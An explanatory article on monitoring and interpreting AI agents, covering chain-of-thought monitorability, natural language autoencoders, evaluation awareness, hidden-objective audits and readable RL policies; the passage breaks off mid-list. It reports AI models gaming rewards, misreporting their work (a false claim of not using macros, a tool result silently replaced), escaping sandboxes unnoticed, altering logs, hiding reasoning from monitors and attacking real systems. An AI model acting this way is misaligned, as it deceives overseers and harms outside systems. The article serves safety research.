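Developers train a language-model agent on tasks such as repairing software so that it passes a set of tests. The agent reasons in writing, acts and receives a score. Training then makes the whole text of a high-scoring attempt, including the reasoning, more likely. If the score depends only on the result, misleading reasoning that ends in the right action gets the same score as honest reasoning. Training therefore favours reasoning that helps the agent score well, whether or not it explains why the agent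 acted.

Agents can also learn to write for whoever is scoring them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, during training, began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose instructions did mention one. It also earned a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic reverted to a version from three days earlier and changed the environments. Two months later it froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as tasks that an agent could pass by cheating.

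To see what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations.

If developers penalised every mention of cheating in an agent's reasoning, the agent could earn more reward by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid this too, but found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought.

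### Why the written reasoning is still worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the best argument for relying on the text: a network has a fixed number of layers, so a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. If one pass through the layers allows ten dependent steps, a plan that takes 200 needs 20 passes, and the agent has to write down intermediate results and read them back 19 times. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require plans of this kind. Agents also often write down reasoning when they don't need to, which lets a monitor catch some other misbehaviour, though less dependably.

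Measurements give this argument some support. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments and found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, which presents these evaluations, Guan, Wang and colleagues write that reading the chain of thought has proven effective at detecting misbehaviour, but warn that this may not hold if training methods, data or scale change.

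Written reasoning is a reliable safeguard only if the agent cannot do something dangerous without writing about it and a monitor recognises the danger when it reads the text. Evidence from 2026 weakens both assumptions.

### Doing more without writing it down

The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report on those tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the main figures.

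The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how many steps the network took. Even so, the set of tasks a model can manage without leaving written traces has grown quickly.

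Newer models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave subjects out unprompted.

In another test, models were asked to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64% of runs. When it did attempt an escape, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

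According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once researchers told them that a monitor was watching. Some of its agents had tried to alter their own activity logs, but they wrote openly about doing so, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team cited the trend toward models becoming harder to monitor as a reason for changing its priorities.

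Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. But a developer who can see less of an agent's reasoning will find it harder to show that the agent is safer, which is a reason to look for the missing reasoning in the agent's activations.

### Turning activations into text

A probe requires someone to name a concept in advance, and a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone must then label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid both steps. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two more copies of the model under study, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one token (a word or part of a word) and describes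 them in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information in the activations.

Training works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record its activations, h, at a middle or late layer.
2. Have another model summarise the text up to each recorded token. Train the verbalizer to produce the summary from h, and the reconstructor to produce h from the summary.
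3. Let the verbalizer write its own description of h, and let the reconstructor turn that description into an estimate, ĥ.
4. Measure the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the squared distance between the two.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the error smaller. Train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.

Step 2 matters because an untrained verbalizer has never received activations as input and writes nonsense. In early experiments that skipped this step, some runs ended in garbled text even as the error fell. In step 5, the researchers also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

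They report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of the recorded activations. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. For example, if the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.9) for the second, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

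The summaries in step 2 gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The NLAs' descriptions therefore leave out 20 to 40% of the variance, and no one knows whether the missing part matters for safety. A high FVE also doesn't prove that each sentence is true, because training doesn't directly reward truth.

The two copies could have developed a private code, in which word order or choice of synonyms carried information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

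### An even answer to a request for an odd number

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that set a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was included, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Its written output was therefore unfaithful by a simple test, because it left out an input that had changed the answer.

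The NLA's descriptions filled the gap. They indicated that the model had registered that even numbers earned the reward, suspected a test of its alignment and was weighing both kinds of answer. To find out whether this was right, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the reconstructor to make a steering vector:

1. They took the NLA's description at the last character of the line that defined the reward.
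2. They replaced its references to a reward with references to a penalty.
3. They passed the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other, which gave a difference, Δ.
4. They repeated this for five descriptions, averaged the differences and added the result to the model's activations at that one token.

The size of the change depends on a strength, α:

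h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, for example, the added vector is half as long as h. The edited vectors made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and had a stronger effect than a random vector. The model still always answered with a number, so the vectors had not simply damaged it.

This is better evidence than a similar experiment on rhymes, in which the descriptions showed the model preparing to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, and the steered model wrote about a mouse or a house roughly half the time. But "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the vector might just have promoted that word. Swapping a reward for a penalty could hardly have promoted odd numbers that way. That edit worked only because the model used the information about the reward to choose its answer.

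The share of even answers changes with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model. The experiment supports the NLA's reading in this one setting, but it provides little evidence about how often Claude chases rewards elsewhere.

A more worrying case occurred during Mythos Preview's training. The task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written reasoning did not discuss this, but the NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader. The researchers report no steering test for this case, so the claim that the model intended to mislead rests on the NLA's descriptions.

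### A tool result of 492 reported as 491

In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. In one example, the user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

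The model's report was misleading even though the number was correct, because a user would wrongly assume that the number came from the tool. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone why the model did this. It might have misread the tool's result, distrusted it or tried to deceive the user.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and returned to that number when it answered. Words related to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

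They checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the earlier number had more influence. This confirms where 491 came from but does not test the claim about deception, which still depends on when certain words appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

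### Invented details and how to read around them

The main fault of NLAs is that their descriptions include made-up details. One description of the rhyming prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check each claim against the original text to find patterns in these errors. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. True claims were more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a poor way to check a single sentence. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout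 training, which suggests that more training of the same kind would not remove them.

All of these results concern claims about the text, which a reader can check. An assessor most wants an NLA's claims about what the model believes or intends, but there is no original to check those against. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that was never in the activations, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

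The researchers' own practice suggests some rules for reading the descriptions:

- Read for themes, and give little weight to names, numbers and quotations.
- Trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.
- Compare every factual claim with the transcript.
- Treat a claim about beliefs or intentions as a hypothesis, and test it by another method, such as steering, changing the input or searching the training data.
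- Don't treat silence as reassurance, because some information in the activations may be impossible for the model to put into words.

An investigation of an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, illustrates these rules. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. Across five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely any other. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with replies still in the original language.

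The computing power the method requires limits how widely it can be used. Training an NLA for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce about five million tokens of description, so in practice researchers have to choose which passages to read.

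### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic uses a simulated scenario in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and discovers a secret it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test. The NLA's description at one point read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it suspected a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

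To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a grader look for signs of evaluation awareness in the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

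| Source of the transcripts | Share with signs of awareness in the activations |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding | 4% |
| Ordinary use of Claude.ai | Below 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed unstated awareness of being tested, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

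No one can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved as it should when they changed the circumstances:

- Real use: awareness was much lower there than in most tests. The 4% for internal coding came from two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering: the researchers added or subtracted a vector for "this is a test" in six evaluations. The measured awareness went up or down accordingly in all six.
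- Realistic wording: they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like messages from real users. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These controls make it likely that the NLA detects something real, but the 26% figure is not an estimate of how often the model believes it is in a test. The count depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript, since a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, and even the tokens next to those statements showed no sign of it. The measurement is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for judging a single one.

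A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. But the earlier steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that suppressing this awareness can bring out misbehaviour. Similarly, according to the blogger akulakov's summary of the safety report on Mythos Preview, that model showed unstated awareness in about 29% of test sessions and cooperated with misuse somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the awareness.

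But awareness does not always make a model look better than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. True and false descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it recognises the test.

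A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its result fits the explanation that Hsu and Arnesen offer, because the models were told what the benchmark measures as well as that they were in one. The environment was built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that said it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

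It is becoming harder to design tests that avoid this problem. In one of the UK institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. When nearly every run contains such a suspicion, an assessor can no longer learn much by comparing runs with and without it. Steering the model to reduce the suspicion, or collecting evidence from real use, then becomes more important.

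### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

To test whether a tool helps uncover hidden objectives, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Marks and colleagues made one from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The resulting model has dozens of odd habits that serve a single objective, to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly.

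Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model investigate the target model. This auditor could talk to the target and, in some conditions, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won if its report showed that the target knew it was exploiting known biases, but not if the report only listed the target's odd habits.

| What the auditor could use | Result |
|---|---|
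| No NLA and no training data | Found the motive less than 3% of the time |
| NLA, but no training data | Found it 12% to 15% of the time |
| All the training data | NLA raised the success rate |
| Only the data containing the invented documents | Search worked well, and the NLA gave no benefit |

The percentages come from Anthropic. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They revealed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that linked them. The NLA revealed the motive but did not help the auditor find many more of the habits. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

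The comparison without training data matters most, because in a real audit the relevant data may be rare or nonexistent. Two details make the result less general. First, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from the invented documents. This is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model would start the same way, but the verbalizer could have contributed some of that knowledge itself. Second, the researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about particular biases but never about the general idea, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

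Even a success rate of 15% means that most audits fail. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and runs an audit that would find one 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, that probability falls only to 46%. Ten independent audits would find a hidden objective about 80% of the time, but repeated audits with the same tools on the same layer are unlikely to be independent.

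### What internals added to an incident inquiry

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described the internet it was using as a simulation in its written reasoning.

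At first, Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value and reported that Claude appeared to have believed it was in a simulation. In a longer assessment published in September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Most of the evidence for the revised conclusion came from the model's behaviour. When researchers showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the attack, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous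 statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

The interpretability tools gave weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model's text referred to a simulation, the NLA descriptions presented the environment as real. A second tool, which compared the activations with those that usually precede a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of tokens) than in comparable text (8.2%). The NLA result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears in an environment that really is simulated. A verbalizer might describe a payment page as real because the page looks real, regardless of what the model believes.

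Researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied this, or 4%, the NLA repeatedly described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the NLA may merely have been describing the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

The company compared answers from another model, an internal one that had also attacked outside systems. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but carried on anyway. It appeared in none of the answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the comparison covered only the 15 remaining answers to that question, finding none with the signal would mean little, since at a rate of 10 in 210 we would expect fewer than one.

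Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive by itself but weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The company still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

A test of the company's own monitoring showed the limits of that trust. One of its monitors is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. In the internal model's case, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.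 An assessor who relies on such a monitor can run it twice, with and without the reasoning, and look closely at any transcript where the verdicts differ.

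## Explanations and readable policies for the people who rely on an agent

A warehouse supervisor, doctor or traffic controller who works with an agent may have only seconds to decide whether to accept its choice, and will not train a probe or patch activations. Researchers have tried to help these people by explaining the network's decisions in a form that non-specialists can follow, and by replacing the network with a policy that people can read. An explanation is worth having only if it is faithful and helps people make better decisions.

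### Four kinds of explanation

| Explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affect this choice? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change for the agent to choose differently? |
| Reward decomposition | What does the agent expect to gain and lose from each action? |
| Behaviour summary | What does the agent do in the situations that matter most? |

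Language-model agents also offer their written reasoning, which may not be faithful either.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affect an agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games:

1. Blur a small patch of the screen and leave the rest unchanged.
2. Run the network on the original image and on the blurred one.
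3. Measure how much the scores for the possible actions change.
4. Repeat this for patches all over the screen, and colour each patch according to its effect.

They measured the effect as

S = ½‖u − u′‖²

where u is the list of action scores for the original image and u′ is the list for the blurred one. Suppose the warehouse robot's scores for left and right are (2, 0.5). If blurring the left aisle changes them to (1, 1.5), the effect is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. If blurring the ceiling changes them to (1.9, 0.5), the effect is only 0.005, so the ceiling stays dark on the map. Covering a patch with a grey square would be simpler, but the square's colour and edges could influence the network themselves.

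Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations are still rare in reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot turns left because the left aisle is 12 metres shorter. A method that looks for the smallest change that would alter this choice will report that the robot would have turned right if the left aisle had been just over 12 metres longer. This is true, but a supervisor would learn more by asking whether the robot would have turned right if someone had been standing in the left aisle. The answer is no, which reveals the fault. Because an agent's choices also have later consequences, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) shows people what would follow from an action the agent did not choose.

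Reward decomposition requires designers to split the reward into types before training. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this for a simple strategy game, with six types such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. For each type c, a separate network estimates how much reward of that type will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. The agent then picks the action with the highest total:

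Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For example, the robot might expect to earn 10 points for a delivery by either aisle. In the left aisle it expects to lose 2 points for time and 1 for collisions, which leaves 7. In the right aisle it expects to lose 4 for time and none for collisions, which leaves 6, so it turns left. A bar chart of these numbers would show the supervisor that the robot is accepting some risk of a collision to save time. The bars add up to the totals that the agent actually compares, but they do not explain how each network arrived at its estimate.

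A behaviour summary describes the policy as a whole. HIGHLIGHTS, which several user studies have tested, shows short clips of important moments from an agent's recorded runs. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in those moments, and so look equally good, even if one is far more capable overall. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that viewers may also assume an agent behaves the same way in situations they have not seen.

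### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on a fault they had planted. They trained some agents with a few added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed which move an expert agent would make, and others with random values in those pixels. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed that the agents trained with the hints were relying on them.

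The maps also helped explain a real failure. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man paid no attention to the ghosts it was supposed to avoid, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

In both cases, the maps showed which pixels mattered, but people often draw much broader conclusions from saliency maps. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on these maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with a further experiment. Some claims could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

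Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games that let them change the game itself, not just the picture. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
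|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels | Move the bricks, and the tunnel with them, to the left or right | The tunnel was highlighted less on the left and more on the right |
| The Amidar agent uses the score on the screen as a guide | Freeze the score, count it down, or change it at random or to zero | The agent earned less, to varying degrees, but the maps hardly changed |
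| The Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close | Move enemies closer or farther away | The highlighting hardly changed |

If the Breakout agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, a tunnel should have stayed about equally important wherever it was. The wall's new position may have been unfamiliar to the agent, so the tunnel could have mattered less there, as the map showed. In that case, the mistake was the general claim that people drew from the first map.

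The Amidar score is a more troubling case. The agent depended on the score in some way, since changing it reduced the reward. But the maps gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce the reward most. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27.

These tests covered only one type of agent and two games, but they support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but don't explain an agent's behavior well by themselves. If a map highlights a person in the left aisle, a supervisor may conclude that the robot has noticed the person. But blurring that patch also hides the far end of the aisle, which the robot may be using to judge the aisle's length. To test whether the robot is responding to the person, someone would have to move the person without changing the aisle.

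### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, a tree might ask whether the left aisle is shorter, then whether someone is standing in it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for copying a network's policy into such a tree:

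1. Let the network act, and record each situation together with the action it chooses.
2. Give more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the network's action from the situation.
4. Let the tree act. Record the situations it reaches, and label each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
5. Add these examples to the earlier ones, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
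6. Keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided, and it has to learn how to recover from them. The weight in step 2 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the value of the situation under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action available. If the network's action is worth 10 and the worst one is worth 9, the weight is 1. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, so that situation will appear ten times as often in the tree's training data. This lets a small tree concentrate on the decisions that matter. For a perfect score in Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions), while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967.

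| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 (perfect) | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 (perfect) | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 (perfect) | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

A computer can also prove things about a tree that would be very hard to prove about a network. For the simplified Pong game, Bastani and colleagues used a program to check whether the tree could ever lose. It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. No number of test games could show this as conclusively, although the proof holds only for the simplified game.

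### Explaining the network or replacing it

A tree like this can either explain the network or replace it, and the two uses require different evidence. If the tree replaces the network, its explanations are always faithful because the tree chooses the actions, so the only question is how well it acts. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree is used to explain them, the explanation is wrong whenever the tree would choose a different action.

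Anyone using the Pong tree to explain the original network would have warned of a flaw that only the tree had. Similarly, the proof that the repaired tree never loses does not apply to the network.

Researchers often measure how faithful a copy is by how often it picks the same action as the network. A figure of 95% sounds high, but an agent makes many decisions in a row. If disagreements are independent, the chance that the two agree on 100 decisions in a row is

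0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. On average they will disagree five times. If one disagreement in 20 leads to an accident, an accident will occur in about 22% of runs. To agree on all 100 decisions 95% of the time, the copy would have to match the network on 99.95% of single decisions. The figures could be worse in practice, because after the first disagreement the copy may face situations in which no one has compared it with the network.

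Where the disagreements occur also matters. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a corridor with a large reward just off its left side and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The best policy walks left and turns off at the correct step. If the corridor takes 33 steps to walk, a policy that always goes left agrees with the best one 97% of the time, but its one different choice makes it miss the turn and earn nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees only 3% of the time but earns more than 98 of a possible 99 points.

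Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found a similar reversal in *ReShap*. They made two copies of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% as much reward. A logistic regression, which scores each action using a weighted sum of the inputs, matched the network in 73.0% of situations and earned 198.4% as much. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure. That is the right choice for a copy that will replace the network, but earning nearly twice the reward is a bad sign in a copy meant to explain it, because the copy must be behaving quite differently.

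### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use readable models when the stakes are high instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matches a model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. If it matched perfectly, no one would need the original model.

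Even a copy that makes almost the same predictions may rely on different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal record. The same mistake is possible with an agent. As long as the yellow sign and the dock are in the same place, a tree that uses the yellow sign as the destination could match the behavior of a warehouse robot that is heading for the dock.

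Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. A model with three short rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Entering that much data also makes errors more likely. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results improved the predictions much more, because it exposed mistakes in the data.

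Her argument is strongest for single predictions based on meaningful facts, such as age or a blood test. Many agents work with camera images and make long sequences of decisions, which makes a readable policy harder to build. The Pong tree received seven numbers, including the ball's position and speed, that something else had to extract from the screen. Qian and colleagues started from images in their Atari experiments, using a network to reduce each image to 16 numbers. Their trees kept nearly all the original reward in two games, but they test conditions such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and no one knows what feature 13 means. In the spacecraft task, where the inputs were physical quantities such as vertical speed, the conditions made sense, but the trees kept only 46% to 82% of the reward.

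Size is the other common objection. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a person can always look up the rules behind a single decision by a VIPER tree, but can't work through a deep tree unaided. The running robot's tree, for example, earned only about 4% less reward than the network, but nobody could keep its 9,757 nodes in mind.

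This objection is weaker than it looks. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so some of their size comes from the method. A single decision can also be easy to follow even in a large tree. If the 769-node Pong tree were evenly balanced, each decision would take only eight or nine questions. A doctor asking why an agent recommended a particular dose may need only the questions that led to it, but an assessor who wants to know where the agent will fail needs the whole tree, or a program that can check it.

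Rudin concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. The extra work and lost income seem justified for an agent that sets drug doses from a dozen laboratory values. Its developers should at least build a readable version and measure how much worse it performs. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a tree could replace KataGo's network or a language model.

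### Readable limits on an opaque agent

Developers can also keep the network and limit what it may do. A shield is a separate program that blocks actions it calculates to be too dangerous, and the agent chooses freely among the rest. The shield needs a model of the surroundings and a definition of an accident. From these it calculates the risk of taking action a in situation s, looking h steps ahead:

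risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the chance of an accident after that if the agent always takes the safest action. Suppose the robot, if it keeps its speed, has a 90% chance of reaching a situation with a risk of 0.01 and a 10% chance of reaching one with a risk of 0.4. The risk of keeping its speed is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, so the shield blocks that action if the limit is 0.02.

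A shield is usually a huge table of situations and permitted actions, which is almost as hard to read as a network. Copying it into one tree does not help much, because a shield often permits several actions at once and the tree becomes very large. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the explanation into three levels. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

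1. The first tree classifies the situation. It is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
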